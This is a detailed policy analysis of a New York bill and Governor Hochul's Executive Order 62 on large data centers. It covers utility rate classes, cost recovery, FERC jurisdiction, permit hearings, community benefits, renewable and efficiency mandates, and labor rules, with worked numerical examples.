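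To protect against this situation, the bill would allow regulations requiring a large data center to provide insurance, a surety bond, a letter of credit or another financial guarantee. With a letter of credit for $87.5 million, a bank would pay the utility if the data center's owner did not. The bill gives the Department of Public Service the power to write these requirements, although Greenberg Traurig writes that utilities would be able to impose them. The department "may" write the regulations but does not have to, so it could leave other customers without this protection.

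Georgia's regulators took a different approach in 2025, approving minimum bills and longer contracts for data centers, according to NARUC, the national association of state utility regulators. Under a minimum bill, a customer that expected to use 100 MW but uses only 40 MW still has to pay toward the equipment the utility built for it. The New York bill does not mention minimum bills, but it requires "additional terms of service" that limit the risk to other customers, so the PSC could require minimum bills.

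### The annual price adjustment

The PSC, working with NYISO, would also have to create a charge that makes large data centers pay for any increase in "commodity prices" attributable to them. It would update the charge every year. The bill uses "commodity prices" mainly for the cost of the power or gas itself, but also includes transmission fees.

New York has done something similar on a small scale. Some upstate towns and villages run their own electric utilities and receive a fixed allocation of cheap hydropower. Once they use it up, they must buy more expensive power, and all their customers share the cost. The New York Public Service Commission (PSC) reports that in 2018 it let these utilities charge separate rates to cryptocurrency mines and other customers that use a lot of power in a small space.

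Suppose a village uses all 10 MW of its hydropower, which costs $20 per megawatt-hour. If a 5 MW cryptocurrency mine opens, the village has to buy another 5 MW at $60, which raises the average price for everyone by two-thirds, to about $33. With a separate rate, the mine pays $60 and everyone else still pays $20.

The mine's effect in the village is easy to prove because the extra purchases match its use. Statewide, wholesale prices also depend on natural gas prices, the weather, plant closures and demand from everyone else. The PSC would therefore have to estimate what prices would have been without large data centers, probably by modeling the market with and without them.

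A small error in the estimate would greatly change what data centers pay. Suppose new data centers draw 500 MW around the clock and raise the wholesale price by $1 per megawatt-hour. If the rest of the state uses an average of 17,500 MW, the increase costs other customers $17,500 an hour, or about $153 million a year. To recover all of it, the PSC would have to charge the data centers an extra $35 for every megawatt-hour they use. If the true increase was only 50 cents, the data centers would overpay by about $77 million a year. Data center companies would have a strong incentive to hire their own experts and contest the model each year.

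The adjustment covers only price increases after the bill becomes law, so in such a dispute, a data center that has used the same 25 MW since 2020 could argue that it caused none of them. The model would also need to account for the power plants that companies may build in response to higher prices, which would bring prices down again after a few years. Data centers in Pennsylvania and New Jersey can raise prices in New York because the states trade power, but the PSC cannot charge those data centers.

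The adjustment would probably be the hardest part of the rate rules to carry out. Even measuring the overall effect on households is difficult, Neuman (2026) reported for NPR in *AI data centers*. The PSC could still produce a defensible estimate, but only an estimate, and the bill calls for a charge that covers "all costs".

### How the PSC would enforce the rules

Once the bill became law, the PSC could not approve a utility's requested rate change unless the proposal included the large data center class and the price adjustment. This gives utilities a strong reason to comply, since they usually need higher rates every few years.

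Con Edison's current rate plan, for example, runs through 2028. The PSC generally takes 11 months to decide, so the company would need to file by about early 2028 to have new rates in January 2029. That filing would have to include the new class, which could then take effect almost a year and a half before the 2030 deadline. The increases the PSC has already approved for 2027 and 2028 could presumably go ahead.

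The rule applies to "any change of rates", with no exception for small utilities or for rate cuts. A private water company with a few hundred customers would have to propose a rate for large data centers before it could raise its prices to pay for a new pump. It could probably copy a short standard form, but the PSC would have to write one first.

The rule would have little effect on a village water system that does not need the PSC's approval for its ordinary rates. The system would still face the 2030 deadline, but the bill sets no penalty for missing it.

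### The limits of state power

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power sales and interstate transmission, while states regulate sales to final customers. On 18 June 2026, two weeks after the Legislature passed the bill, FERC ordered NYISO and five other grid operators to justify or change their rules for large customers.

*FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (Nelson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that FERC claimed exclusive authority over transmission rates for service to large customers and over the costs of the network upgrades that this service requires. FERC acknowledged that states still control the terms of retail sales, including how to divide costs among retail customers.

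The separate class therefore looks fairly safe. If FERC approves a $10 million transmission charge for a New York utility, the PSC cannot reduce it or refuse to let the utility recover it. But the PSC can decide that large data centers should pay the charge instead of households.

The price adjustment is more open to challenge. In 2016 the US Supreme Court struck down a Maryland program that changed what a power plant earned from a federally regulated auction. A data center company could argue that New York was doing the same to the price the company paid. The PSC would answer that it was adjusting a retail bill, not the wholesale price. The company would have a stronger argument if it bought power directly in NYISO's market.

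Data centers might also pay twice for the same upgrade. According to *Large Load FERC Show Cause Order*, a NYISO presentation (Gilbraith and Stuart, 2026), FERC wants large customers' suppliers to sign agreements with a minimum payment toward transmission costs. This would keep others from paying if a project uses less power than expected or never opens. FERC's definition of a large load starts at 50 MW, so a 30 MW data center would face only the state's rules, but a 60 MW one could face both state and federal rules. To prevent double payment, the PSC would need to subtract any federal payment from the costs it assigned to the class.

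The federal rules are still unsettled. New York's transmission companies told FERC that they needed another 90 days because the issues were complex (FERC, 2026). They planned to propose rules on cost recovery and on crediting large customers' payments against what other customers owe. Major grid operators filed their proposals on 16 November, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). With the full extension, NYISO's response would have been due around then.

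FERC has also protected state authority. In October it rejected most of a plan by PJM, the grid operator for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and other states, to cut power to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. One reason was that the plan intruded on that authority, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

Two public suppliers, the Long Island Power Authority and the New York Power Authority, might fall outside both sets of rules. Barclay Damon's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Issues Show Cause Orders Regarding Large Load Interconnection* (2026) notes that FERC's order does not cover them. The PSC does not set their rates, and the bill's rate sections do not name them. This could be a big gap, because the New York Power Authority is the listed utility for 43% of the load in NYISO's queue.

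### What the PSC is already doing

Hochul announced her own plan in January. It would require large power users that do not bring many jobs or other benefits to generate their own electricity or pay more for grid power, according to Bloomberg's *New York Tells Data Centers They Must Pay More for Power* (2026).

The New York Public Service Commission (PSC) opened a case on the plan on 12 February. It said it might require data centers to supply their own generation or storage, use less electricity when the grid is strained, sign long-term contracts or pay extra charges. The PSC took public comments in April and May. Its staff must hold at least one technical conference before 31 December 2026 and write a paper with recommendations by 12 February 2027, though the PSC's secretary can extend these deadlines.

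The PSC's case covers every kind of large customer, not just data centers. The bill's new class would exclude Micron's chip factories, so the bill would not stop a utility from spreading the cost of upgrades for them among other customers. The PSC could also give more lenient terms to a data center with many jobs than to one with few, while the bill would put both in the same class.

But the PSC has not committed to a particular rule, and its work could take a while. In September it issued a draft plan for an environmental review that covers possible changes to cost-allocation rules, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs*. The PSC would normally have to finish that review before changing the rules. The bill would set a firm deadline and leave the PSC less room to compromise on who pays.

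### The debate over household bills

Utility costs, including who should pay to expand the grid, were a major issue in New York's 2026 elections, according to *Utility costs and data centers put energy policy at center* (2026). Gonzalez argued for the bill partly on these grounds, saying that corporations should "pay their fair share of the costs" (quoted in Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*).

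Consumer advocates have generally welcomed state action. After the governor's July order, Horner (2026) wrote in *Gov. Hochul sides with utility ratepayers* that New York had become a leader in protecting customers from rate increases caused by data centers.

The industry mostly objects to the combined effect of the bill's requirements. Cuddy & Feder list the special rates among several requirements that would create an "extraordinarily difficult" environment for building data centers. Paying more is less controversial in principle, and the New York Public Service Commission notes that some data centers have publicly committed to paying higher electricity costs or buying their own generation. A company can accept its own upgrade costs, which it can estimate before building, and still object to an annual price adjustment it cannot predict.

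Utilities earn a return on what they build, so large data centers are good business for them as long as someone reliably pays. Separate rates and guarantees would help ensure payment, but a utility could lose revenue if high charges drove the data centers away.

Even if data centers pay directly for upgrades, some costs could still shift to other customers. Federal officials proposed in 2025 that large customers pay 100% of network upgrade costs. In response, WIRES, a transmission industry group, filed a paper on this risk, according to Joint Consumer Advocates (2026), a filing by consumer advocates from Pennsylvania, Delaware and New Jersey. For example, a data center could pay for its own upgrade and then argue that it owes nothing toward the rest of the grid.

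Large data centers can also lower other customers' bills. Burgess (2026) argues in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* that rates should fall when a utility's sales grow faster than its costs. He accuses some utilities of preventing this by combining old, lower sales figures with current costs when they request new rates. In the $100 million example, if the data center paid $15 million a year in delivery charges and cost the utility $10 million to serve, the remaining $5 million could cut each other customer's bill by $5.

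The bill is meant only to stop data centers from raising other customers' utility bills. Georgia's regulators went further in 2024 and ordered the state's main utility to ensure that data centers reduced other customers' bills, according to NARUC. New York could do the same under the bill, because the costs it lists are a minimum and the PSC could also charge large data centers a substantial share of the cost of the existing grid.

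## Lasting rules on hearings, local benefits, renewable power and labor

Separate utility rates are one of several obligations in the bill that would remain after the freeze ends. Data centers of 20 MW or more would need a public hearing before getting DEC permits, and new ones would have to pay for improvements in their host communities. Rules on renewable power and construction labor would apply to data centers of 5 MW or more, and efficiency goals to those of 1 MW or more. Some of these obligations would apply to data centers that have been running for years.

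### A hearing before any DEC permit

Under section 31-0105 of the bill, as printed by the New York State Senate, DEC could not approve anything for a large data center until at least three months after an in-person public hearing in a host community. The developer would hold the hearing and give residents at least 30 days' notice, which would have to include:

- the time and place of the hearing
- a summary of the project and its specific location
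- a detailed explanation of its expected energy use and effects on the energy system
- a detailed explanation of its expected water use and effects on wastewater
- the state and local incentives it has received or is applying for

At the hearing, the developer would have to explain how it planned to reduce harm to the community and its environment. The developer would pay all costs, including those of DEC and the Department of Public Service.

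The notice may turn out to be more useful than the hearing, because a developer would have to publish its energy and water figures to get a permit. Developers have been so reluctant to share these figures that some have had local officials sign non-disclosure agreements, Inside Climate News reported. But a developer could wait until 30 days before the hearing to publish them, when it might already have spent a year in front of the town planning board.

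Kelles's New York State Assembly newsletter includes "environmental impacts" among the things developers would have to disclose, but the bill's list is narrower. The notice would not have to cover noise or diesel exhaust, so residents might have to raise those subjects themselves at the hearing.

DEC would not have to respond to what people said at the hearing, and the developer would not have to change its plans. A hearing also would not expire. If a developer held one in January 2028, that hearing could cover a stormwater permit in April 2028 and an air permit in 2031, even if the project had doubled in size by then. DEC and the PSC could prevent this, because the bill lets them set further requirements for hearings.

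### Whether renewals need a hearing

The freeze's exemptions for renewals, changes to existing approvals and projects already under construction do not apply to the hearing rule.

In Lansing, Cayuga Operating Company could ask DEC to add cooling for TeraWulf's data center to its lake water permit. The freeze would not prevent DEC from agreeing, but the hearing rule would probably apply because the data center is still only a proposal. With 30 days' notice and a three-month wait, the change would take at least four months.

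It is less clear whether an operating data center would need a hearing to renew a permit. The best argument that it would is that the freeze exempts renewals from its ban on issuing "any permit", which legislators had no reason to do unless they thought the ban would otherwise cover them. The hearing rule uses the same list of approvals without the exemption. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2014) for DEC's permit procedures also counts a renewal as a "permit", although that definition applies only to its own article of the law.

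However, the hearing must take place where the "proposed large data center is to be constructed", which makes little sense for one that opened in 2020. Kelles and the Business Council of New York State, which opposes the bill, both describe the rule as applying to new data centers.

The broader reading would also have odd results. DEC normally has 15 days to decide on a routine renewal, but if the law requires a hearing, DEC must treat the request as a new permit application, according to the New York State Senate's *Permit modifications, suspensions, revocations, renewals, reissuances and recertifications*. Fuel tank registrations last five years, so a data center might have to hold a public hearing every five years just to keep its tanks registered.

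The narrower reading is therefore better for routine renewals. A new building at an existing site is harder to classify, because it is both an expansion and something "to be constructed". A cautious owner would hold the hearing, since opponents could otherwise ask a court to cancel the permit.

### Paying for improvements in host communities

Section 8 of the bill would make each new large data center fund a program of local benefits. An existing large data center would have to do the same if it expanded by 20 MW or more. The program has three parts:

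| Part | What the data center would pay for |
| --- | --- |
| Homes | Heat pumps, heat pump water heaters, solar panels and batteries |
| Community infrastructure | Broadband, drinking water systems, publicly or community-owned renewable power, transmission lines, and measures to reduce the data center's noise and pollution |
| Water protection | Measures to prevent water pollution, shortages and strain on sewers |

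The bill does not set an amount. The PSC would have to open a proceeding within 90 days to design the program. It would consider what residents wanted, how much electricity and water the data center would use, and how many utility customers the community had. Low- and moderate-income households and disadvantaged communities would get priority.

These factors do not determine a specific payment. A 100 MW data center running at 80% of its peak would use about 24 times as much electricity as a town of 4,000 households. The PSC could use that to justify a very large payment, or it could decide on a smaller one because a town of that size needs a limited number of heat pumps. If it chose $50,000 per megawatt, the data center would owe $5 million, enough to buy heat pumps for roughly 250 to 330 homes at $15,000 to $20,000 each.

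The water protection requirement is more open-ended. The data center would have to fund all appropriate measures "necessary to fully prevent" the harm, whatever they cost, unless the separate water rates already dealt with it. The bill gives closed-loop cooling as an example, which recirculates water instead of evaporating it. This saves a lot of water but usually uses more electricity, so it could make the bill's efficiency goals harder to meet.

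Some of the community benefits are things a responsible developer might have to pay for anyway. A developer that installed quieter fans, for example, could argue that they counted as "noise mitigation" and spend less on broadband. The PSC could refuse to count them, but the list as written gives the developer a fair argument.

Kelles writes that audited annual reports would show whether communities were getting the benefits they were promised. The bill calls only for audited financial reports on the fund. These would show, for example, that a data center had spent $2 million on heat pumps, but not necessarily how many homes had received one.

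The bill also sets no deadline for the PSC to finish its proceeding. A data center that got its permits soon after the freeze could open before the program existed, and the bill does not specify whether it would have to pay later. Each data center would have to hold a hearing in a host community to inform the PSC's proceeding. A developer might try to combine this hearing with the one for its DEC permits, which the bill does not seem to forbid.

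The Long Island Power Authority, which serves Nassau and Suffolk counties and the Rockaways in Queens, would run its own program with the same objectives and "in the same manner". Its territory includes Brookhaven, where the town supervisor wanted the state to support a regional approach to siting data centers, according to Newsday (2026).

Opponents have shown little concern about local benefits. The Business Council of New York State expects the PSC to consider community benefit agreements in its existing case on large power users. IBEW Local 43, the electrical workers' union in central New York, supports "meaningful community benefits" in its *Opposition to Proposed Data Center Moratorium Legislation*, but would rather spend the money on substations, energy storage and training. Those projects would employ its members, but a family living next to the data center would notice them less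 than a new heat pump.

### Renewable power from 2030

Every data center with a peak load of 5 MW or more, including existing ones, would have to get a rising share of its electricity from renewable sources. An independent verifier acceptable to the PSC would check each data center's figures every year.

A 100 MW data center that runs at 80% of its peak on average uses 700,800 megawatt-hours a year (100 × 0.8 × 8,760 hours). It would need:

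| Years | Renewable share | Renewable electricity per year | Solar capacity that would produce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030–34 | One third | 233,600 MWh | 178 MW |
| 2035–39 | Two thirds | 467,200 MWh | 356 MW |
| 2040 onward | 90% | 630,720 MWh | 480 MW |

The last column assumes that solar panels in New York average 15% of their maximum output because of nights, clouds and winter. The Business Council of New York State puts the figure slightly lower. A data center would need less wind capacity than solar capacity, since wind turbines produce more electricity per megawatt installed.

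Cuddy & Feder give the requirement's first year as 2032, but it is 2030 in the bill. Public Citizen's *New York Governor Hochul’s Data Center Moratorium Omits Stronger Climate Provisions* describes the 90% rule as a mandate for "all data centers", which leaves out the 5 MW minimum.

### What counts as renewable

The bill uses the definition of renewable power from the state's renewable energy program. The New York State Senate's *Establishment of a renewable energy program* (2023) lists solar, wind, hydroelectric, geothermal, tidal and wave power, along with fuel cells that do not use fossil fuel, but does not include nuclear power.

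Hydropower counts regardless of the dam's age, so a data center could meet the requirement by contracting for power from a dam built in the 1950s, without anyone building a new wind or solar farm. Whoever used that hydropower before would have to get electricity from somewhere else, quite possibly a gas plant. To prevent this, the bill would need to require new renewable power.

The bill also counts electricity annually and does not require the renewable power to come from New York. A data center with enough solar contracts could meet its target with surplus power from June afternoons and still run on gas on a January night. The PSC would have to decide whether to accept a contract with a Texas wind farm, or whether a data center could buy certificates for renewable power that someone else had used.

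Lenient answers would make the early targets easy for the largest technology companies to meet. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all said they buy enough renewable power to match their annual electricity use. Clara Vondrich of Public Citizen disputes that this makes their data centers clean, and points out that Microsoft's electricity use has grown nearly 250% since 2020. A bank with one 6 MW data center might find the rule harder to meet than Microsoft would, because the bank has no team that buys power from wind farms.

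The bill separately requires these data centers to get as much of their energy from on-site renewable sources as is "technologically, environmentally, and practically feasible". This rule has no starting year, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. It would achieve little in a city, because a 50,000-square-foot roof has room for only about 500 kilowatts of solar panels. Their average output would be around 75 kilowatts, less than 1% of what a 10 MW data center needs.

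These energy rules set no penalty for falling short, so the consequence of missing the targets is unclear. The PSC can suspend the obligations in the state's own renewable program if they threaten safe and adequate service, but the bill gives it no such power over the data center targets. A data center that could not find enough renewable power would be breaking the law and would have no way to ask for an exception.

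### Objections to the renewable rules

The Business Council of New York State's most convincing objection is that the bill doesn't count nuclear power toward its targets. A data center that ran entirely on nuclear power would miss every target, even though its electricity would produce almost no emissions. State law calls for a zero-emission grid by 2040, and nuclear plants can help supply it. Hochul has directed the New York Power Authority to develop new nuclear capacity, so she may well want this changed before signing. Counting nuclear power would take a simple chapter amendment, though some of the bill's environmental supporters would dislike it.

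The council's warning about land is weaker. The council says a 20 MW data center could need more than 500 acres of solar panels, at 4 to 8 acres per megawatt. That is about right if solar supplies all the electricity for a data center running at full power. For the one-third target and an average load of 80%, the same method gives about 140 to 280 acres. Some or all of the panels could also be off-site, since the rule requires on-site power only as far as feasible.

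More broadly, New York may not be able to build enough renewable power. According to NYISO, power plants with 4.4 gigawatts of capacity have closed or stopped operating since 2019, while the state has added only 2.9 gigawatts. NYISO says the grid's safety margins are the narrowest in recent years and warns that wind, solar and short-duration batteries cannot yet fully replace the older plants during long periods of stress.

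NYISO forecasts that large loads will use 15.1 million megawatt-hours in 2030. One third of that is about 5 million, roughly what all of New York's wind farms produce in a year. This is only a rough guide to how much the data centers would need, since the forecast is not limited to data centers.

Supporters reply that renewable power is the better way to meet the new demand. Earthjustice argues in readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026) that renewable energy with storage is "faster, cheaper and far less polluting" than new fossil fuel plants, citing modeling by the think tank Energy Innovation. The Regional Plan Association adds that New York imports all its fossil fuels, which exposes the state to price shocks from events such as the Iran war.

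Both sides could be right, because they are partly talking about different things. New solar and wind farms can supply cheap electricity over a year, but NYISO has to meet demand during a cold, still week in January. The bill's targets cover only the annual total and do not require data centers to pay for batteries, which would do more for reliability. How fast developers can build is also uncertain, since NYISO notes that local siting, environmental permits and financing can all delay projects after the grid studies are done.

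### Efficiency goals for every data center

The bill would require the New York State Energy Research and Development Authority (NYSERDA), which funds energy research and clean energy projects, to set efficiency goals within a year for data centers of 1 MW or more. NYSERDA would have to work with the PSC, NYISO and the state's Climate Action Council. The bill's term for the agency is "the authority," which means NYSERDA in the part of the Public Authorities Law where the rule would go, according to the New York State Senate's *Definitions*. Best Law Firms also names NYSERDA, while Cuddy & Feder mistakenly takes the term to mean the PSC.

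The goals would cover how data centers are designed and run, including the reuse of waste heat. They would have to "align with the benchmarks" in New York's 2019 climate law, which is an awkward fit because it mostly sets emissions limits and clean power targets rather than building efficiency standards. The industry usually measures efficiency by dividing a data center's total power by the power that reaches the computers. A data center with 16 MW of servers and 4.8 MW of cooling and other equipment scores 1.3, and a perfect score is 1. NYSERDA could set a maximum score, but it would have to choose the number itself.

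The goals look mandatory despite their name. Data centers already operating when the bill became law would have two years "to comply", and those that opened within the following year would have one year. The Business Council of New York State therefore calls the goals "really mandates", and the bill's wording supports that. Inside Climate News, however, describes a milder duty to make efforts toward the goals. The bill sets no penalty for noncompliance here either.

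The bill does not say when the two years begin, but they presumably run from the date NYSERDA sets the goals. If they ran from the day the bill became law, a data center with only one year to comply could have to meet the goals on the day NYSERDA announced them. Data centers that opened later would get no grace period, but they could design their buildings around the goals. NYSERDA would also have to review the goals every year, so an owner could finish an expensive upgrade and then find that the goals had changed.

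The council has a good point about waste heat, which usually leaves a data center as warm air or water that is not hot enough for most industrial uses and is expensive to move far. Many data centers are also deliberately built away from the homes and offices that could use the heat. Kenwood in Albany might be an exception, because the developers may build apartments next to the data center. The host community program could help pay for the pipes, since its list of home technologies includes "thermal energy networks", which carry heat between buildings.

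### Wages, apprentices and American steel

Section 10 of the bill would require contractors to pay prevailing wages when they build a data center of 5 MW or more, or expand one to that size. Prevailing wages are the hourly pay and benefits that the state sets for each trade and area on public works, and they usually follow local union contracts. A nonunion contractor could do the work if it paid these rates, although Newsday and Cuddy & Feder both describe the bill as requiring union labor.

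A developer would be exempt from the state's wage rules if it signed a project labor agreement with the building trades unions before work began. These agreements set pay and conditions for the whole project, and only contractors that sign them can work on it. The exemption would not cover the rules on apprentices or steel.

Developers would have to use apprentices, or provide other training in trades that have no apprenticeship program. They would also have to consider programs that recruit local and disadvantaged workers. After construction, prevailing wages would still apply to "building service work", which generally means jobs such as cleaning and security. This requirement would probably not cover server technicians.

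Iron and steel would have to come from the United States, and every step of making a steel product, from melting to coating, would have to take place there. Kelles writes that there are "limited exceptions under existing law", but the bill's steel rule contains no waiver for high prices or shortages. The rule would clearly apply to beams and reinforcing bars, but it is less clear whether it would apply to a steel server rack, because it covers steel "used or supplied for construction".

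The labor rules would start immediately, with no exemption for projects already underway. The owner of a half-built 12 MW data center might already have signed contracts at lower wages. Courts generally avoid applying new laws to past conduct, so the owner should not owe back pay for work done before the bill became law, but the state could argue that the higher rates applied from that day.

The Business Council of New York State says prevailing wages would add significantly to costs but does not give a figure. If, for example, labor made up a quarter of the cost of a $500 million data center and prevailing wages raised labor costs by 20%, the total would rise by $25 million, or 5%. The increase would be smaller on projects that would have used union contractors anyway.

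The council also says this would be the first time New York had required prevailing wages on private projects that get no state or local economic development assistance. It seems to overlook a recent law that requires them when private utilities dig up public streets. Still, extending the rule to ordinary private buildings would be a big step, and other industries might reasonably wonder whether it would later apply to them.

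### Why the unions still oppose the bill

Construction unions like the labor rules but oppose the bill because of the freeze. Gary LaBarbera, president of the New York State Building and Construction Trades Council, which represents 200,000 workers, told Newsday that its members recognize the strong labor standards but "strongly oppose the one-year moratorium". IBEW Local 43 supports prevailing wages and wants data centers to pay for the infrastructure they need, but it asked legislators to reject the bill because it expected the freeze to send jobs to other states.

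Gonzalez told Inside Climate News that data centers create few jobs for the money they cost, and that grid improvements identified through the bill would provide work. The first claim is much stronger for permanent jobs than for construction jobs, which are the ones these unions care about. The second is speculative because the bill orders studies of data centers but does not fund any grid projects.

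The freeze would stop the big projects, which employ the most people for the longest time. Data centers between 5 and 20 MW could still get DEC permits, and they would have to follow the new labor rules.

Other states have offered unions labor standards without a freeze. Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro proposed standards, written with union leaders, that would require prevailing wages, training plans and at least 200 construction jobs, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. Hochul could similarly shorten the freeze and keep the labor rules.

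Organized labor as a whole is less united. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) describes a split within the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation. The building trades want the construction work, while some members of other unions worry that the AI run in the data centers will eventually take their jobs.

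## How the governor's July 2026 order differs from the bill

Executive Order 62 has been in force since Governor Hochul signed it on 14 July 2026. It pauses some DEC permits for data centers of 50 MW or more until the state finishes an environmental study. The bill, which she has not signed, would start at 20 MW, stop more kinds of approvals and end its freeze after one year. The order includes no binding version of most of the bill's lasting rules, so supporters still want her to sign the bill.

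### What the order pauses

DEC must set aside applications for "any discretionary permit, approval, license, or similar permission" to build or expand a data center of 50 MW or more, according to *New York Governor Issues First Statewide Moratorium on Large-Scale Data Centers* from ECOS, the national association of state environmental agencies. An application can go ahead if DEC declared it complete before 14 July. Local governments can keep issuing their own permits.

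The pause covers only discretionary approvals, which makes it much narrower than the bill's freeze. An approval is discretionary when the agency has to use judgment, for example about how much pollution to allow, and ministerial when the agency must grant it to anyone who meets fixed requirements. The law firm Davis Polk's summary, *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), counts registrations and coverage under DEC's existing general permits as ministerial. A 60 MW data center can therefore still register its fuel tanks and get stormwater coverage during the pause. The bill would stop the registration and probably the stormwater coverage.

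Some very large projects might avoid the order entirely. A 60 MW data center would need no discretionary approval from DEC if it were built on an old industrial site, used city water, stayed out of wetlands, and kept its generators' emissions low enough to need only an air registration. Earthjustice and 23 other groups raised this problem in November and asked the state to study a mandatory permit for every new or expanding data center.

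DEC can now require applicants to state whether a project involves a data center before it declares an application complete, according to Trinity Consultants' *New York Pauses NYSDEC Permitting with First Moratorium for Large Data Centers*. This would make it harder to avoid the order by describing a data center as something else.

### Which data centers the order covers

According to Davis Polk, the order covers sites that provide data storage, cloud computing or content delivery around the clock and have features such as backup power or specialized cooling. A site must also use, or be able to use, at least 50 MW, so one that could draw 55 MW is covered even if its owner expects to use only 40 MW.

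DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) in one place gives the threshold as "over 50" MW, which would exclude a project of exactly 50 MW. Five projects on NYISO's May list are that size, so the wording could matter if any of them is a data center.

The order may not apply to cryptocurrency mines, because they do not store data for customers or provide cloud computing or content delivery. The bill would cover mines as "computing infrastructure". The order probably does cover Vulcan's plan to turn its mine on Seneca Lake into a data center.

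The order also counts facilities on the same or neighboring sites together, and Davis Polk does not mention any requirement that they share an owner. Two unrelated, neighboring 30 MW data centers might therefore count as 60 MW. Under the bill they would count separately, though each would be large enough for the freeze to apply.

The order's exemptions are broader than the bill's, covering facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The bill has no exemption for medical care or for private universities, although DLA Piper writes that both measures exempt all four uses. A 60 MW supercomputer at Columbia, for example, would be exempt only from the order. The order also exempts the Empire AI consortium by name, but Empire AI's status under the bill is uncertain.

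An AI company probably could not claim the research exemption for a campus where it trains experimental models. Foley & Lardner describes the exemption as covering "specified research", and Davis Polk's examples are quantum computing and biomedical research.

### The order and the bill compared

| | Executive Order 62 | The bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Uses or can use 50 MW or more | Peak demand of 20 MW or more for the freeze |
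| DEC approvals affected | Discretionary approvals for construction or expansion | Any new permit, registration or other approval |
| DEC's review of applications | Stops for incomplete applications | Continues |
| Exempt projects | Those with applications DEC had declared complete before 14 July 2026 | Those that start construction by the effective date; changes and renewals of existing approvals |
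| Exempt facilities | Mainly manufacturing, research, education or medical care | Manufacturing; research facilities under public institutions |
| End date | When the state submits its final study and findings | One year after the effective date |
| Study and author | Generic environmental impact statement by the Department of Public Service | Environmental impact report by DEC |
| Lasting rules | None that bind data centers directly; agencies must consider new ones | Hearings, separate utility rates, local benefits, renewable power, efficiency and labor |
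| How to change or end it | The governor signs another order, or the Legislature passes a law | The Legislature passes another law |

Hochul could lower the order's threshold to 20 MW or end the pause without a vote or a hearing, but if the bill became law, she would need the Legislature to change it.

DLA Piper points out that the order has no exemption for projects already under construction. If the owner of a half-built 60 MW data center had not completed its air permit application by 14 July, the application is on hold. The bill would let DEC approve it.

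### When the order's pause ends

Lawyers disagree about whether the order lasts a year. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, write that it pauses permits "for up to one year". But Davis Polk and DLA Piper write that the pause lasts until the Department of Public Service submits the final generic environmental impact statement and its findings. *New York reviews AI data centers as report warns of a rush* (2026), a Finger Lakes news report from 1 December, gives the same end condition. Foley & Lardner say the order has no fixed deadline and attribute the one-year figure to Hochul's description of how long the study would take.

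The more detailed readings agree, so "one year" is best read as an estimate. The pause will continue past 14 July 2027 if the department hasn't finished its study by then, and it could end sooner if the department finishes early.

The department could finish by July 2027, but the schedule would be tight. The public could comment on the study's scope until 4 November 2026. The department still has to settle that scope, publish a draft statement, hold a hearing, take comments for at least 30 days and publish the final version. It must then wait at least 10 days before issuing findings. If it published the draft in mid-March and took comments until mid-May, it would have about seven weeks to answer them and still issue findings by 14 July.

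The department might want to wait for the staff's recommendations in the PSC's existing case on large power users before publishing the draft. It is doing the study within that case, and the recommendations are due on 12 February 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review*. The study is supposed to assess changes to the rules on grid connections and costs, which is easier once the staff has proposed specific changes.

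Assemblymember Kelles wrote in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response* that she was encouraged that the order's open-ended pause would last until the state had completed its review. Her own bill does not guarantee that its pause would last that long.

Because the pause is linked to the study, asking for more hearings or a broader scope is in effect asking for a longer pause, and developers have a reason to want a quick, narrow study.

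### Three data centers under both measures

Suppose Hochul signs the bill on 15 December 2026. None of these data centers has started construction, and each needs an air permit from DEC.

| Data center | Under the order alone | If the bill also became law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 MW | DEC can approve it now | No approval before 15 December 2027 |
| 60 MW, application complete before 14 July | DEC can approve it now | No approval before 15 December 2027 |
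| 60 MW, application incomplete | On hold until the study is final | No approval until both the study is final and the freeze has ended |

The bill would make the most difference to projects such as a 30 MW data center, which the order does not affect. Davis Polk suggests that clients consider redesigning projects to fall below 50 MW, but Foley & Lardner warns that such projects could still face a 20 MW threshold later. For example, a developer that cut a 60 MW project to 49 MW would avoid the order but still be subject to the bill's freeze if it became law.

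The owner of the 60 MW data center would want its permit before Hochul signed the bill, because its complete application would not help after that.

The bill might delay the third data center by several more months, or by very little. If the state finished its study on 14 July 2027, DEC could resume its review then but could not issue the permit until 15 December. If the study took until March 2028, the bill's freeze would already have ended, and only the order would still be holding up the permit. Either way, the developer would have to hold the public hearing required by the bill before getting the permit. Hochul could simplify this by revoking the order when she signed the bill, but the bill does not require her to.

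Few data centers probably had complete applications by July. Under state environmental review rules, an application is not complete until the agency leading the project's review has either found that the project would not do significant harm or accepted a draft impact statement. For many projects, that agency is the town planning board.

Lansing's planning board found TeraWulf's plans incomplete in April, so any application for the project's wetlands or air permits was almost certainly still incomplete in July. The Cornell Daily Sun reported that the order put the project in question. TeraWulf is still pursuing the project and has scheduled an open house for 1 December, and the town can continue its own review during the pause.

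### Progress on the study

The PSC issued a draft scope for the study in mid-September. It also formally found that its proposed changes could significantly affect the environment, which required a full impact statement. According to *New York data center review will examine utility costs*, the statement would separate the effects of construction from those of operation and compare alternatives, including taking no action.

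The "no action" alternative has become one of the main disputes. In the draft, it means that data centers continue to be built under existing rules. The 24 groups want the state to consider a New York with no new or expanded data centers. The draft's approach makes sense if the decision is how to connect data centers to the grid, but it cannot show the full harm from building them because both sides of the comparison include new ones. The governor's order calls for a study of data centers' effects, so the groups have a good case for adding their alternative.

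New York City also asked for changes to the study, including an assessment of the combined and indirect effects of data centers and a fuller record on grid reliability, water, environmental justice and climate. Earthjustice presents the city's comments as support for its own criticism, but the city used milder language, writing that "certain aspects" of the draft needed clarification.

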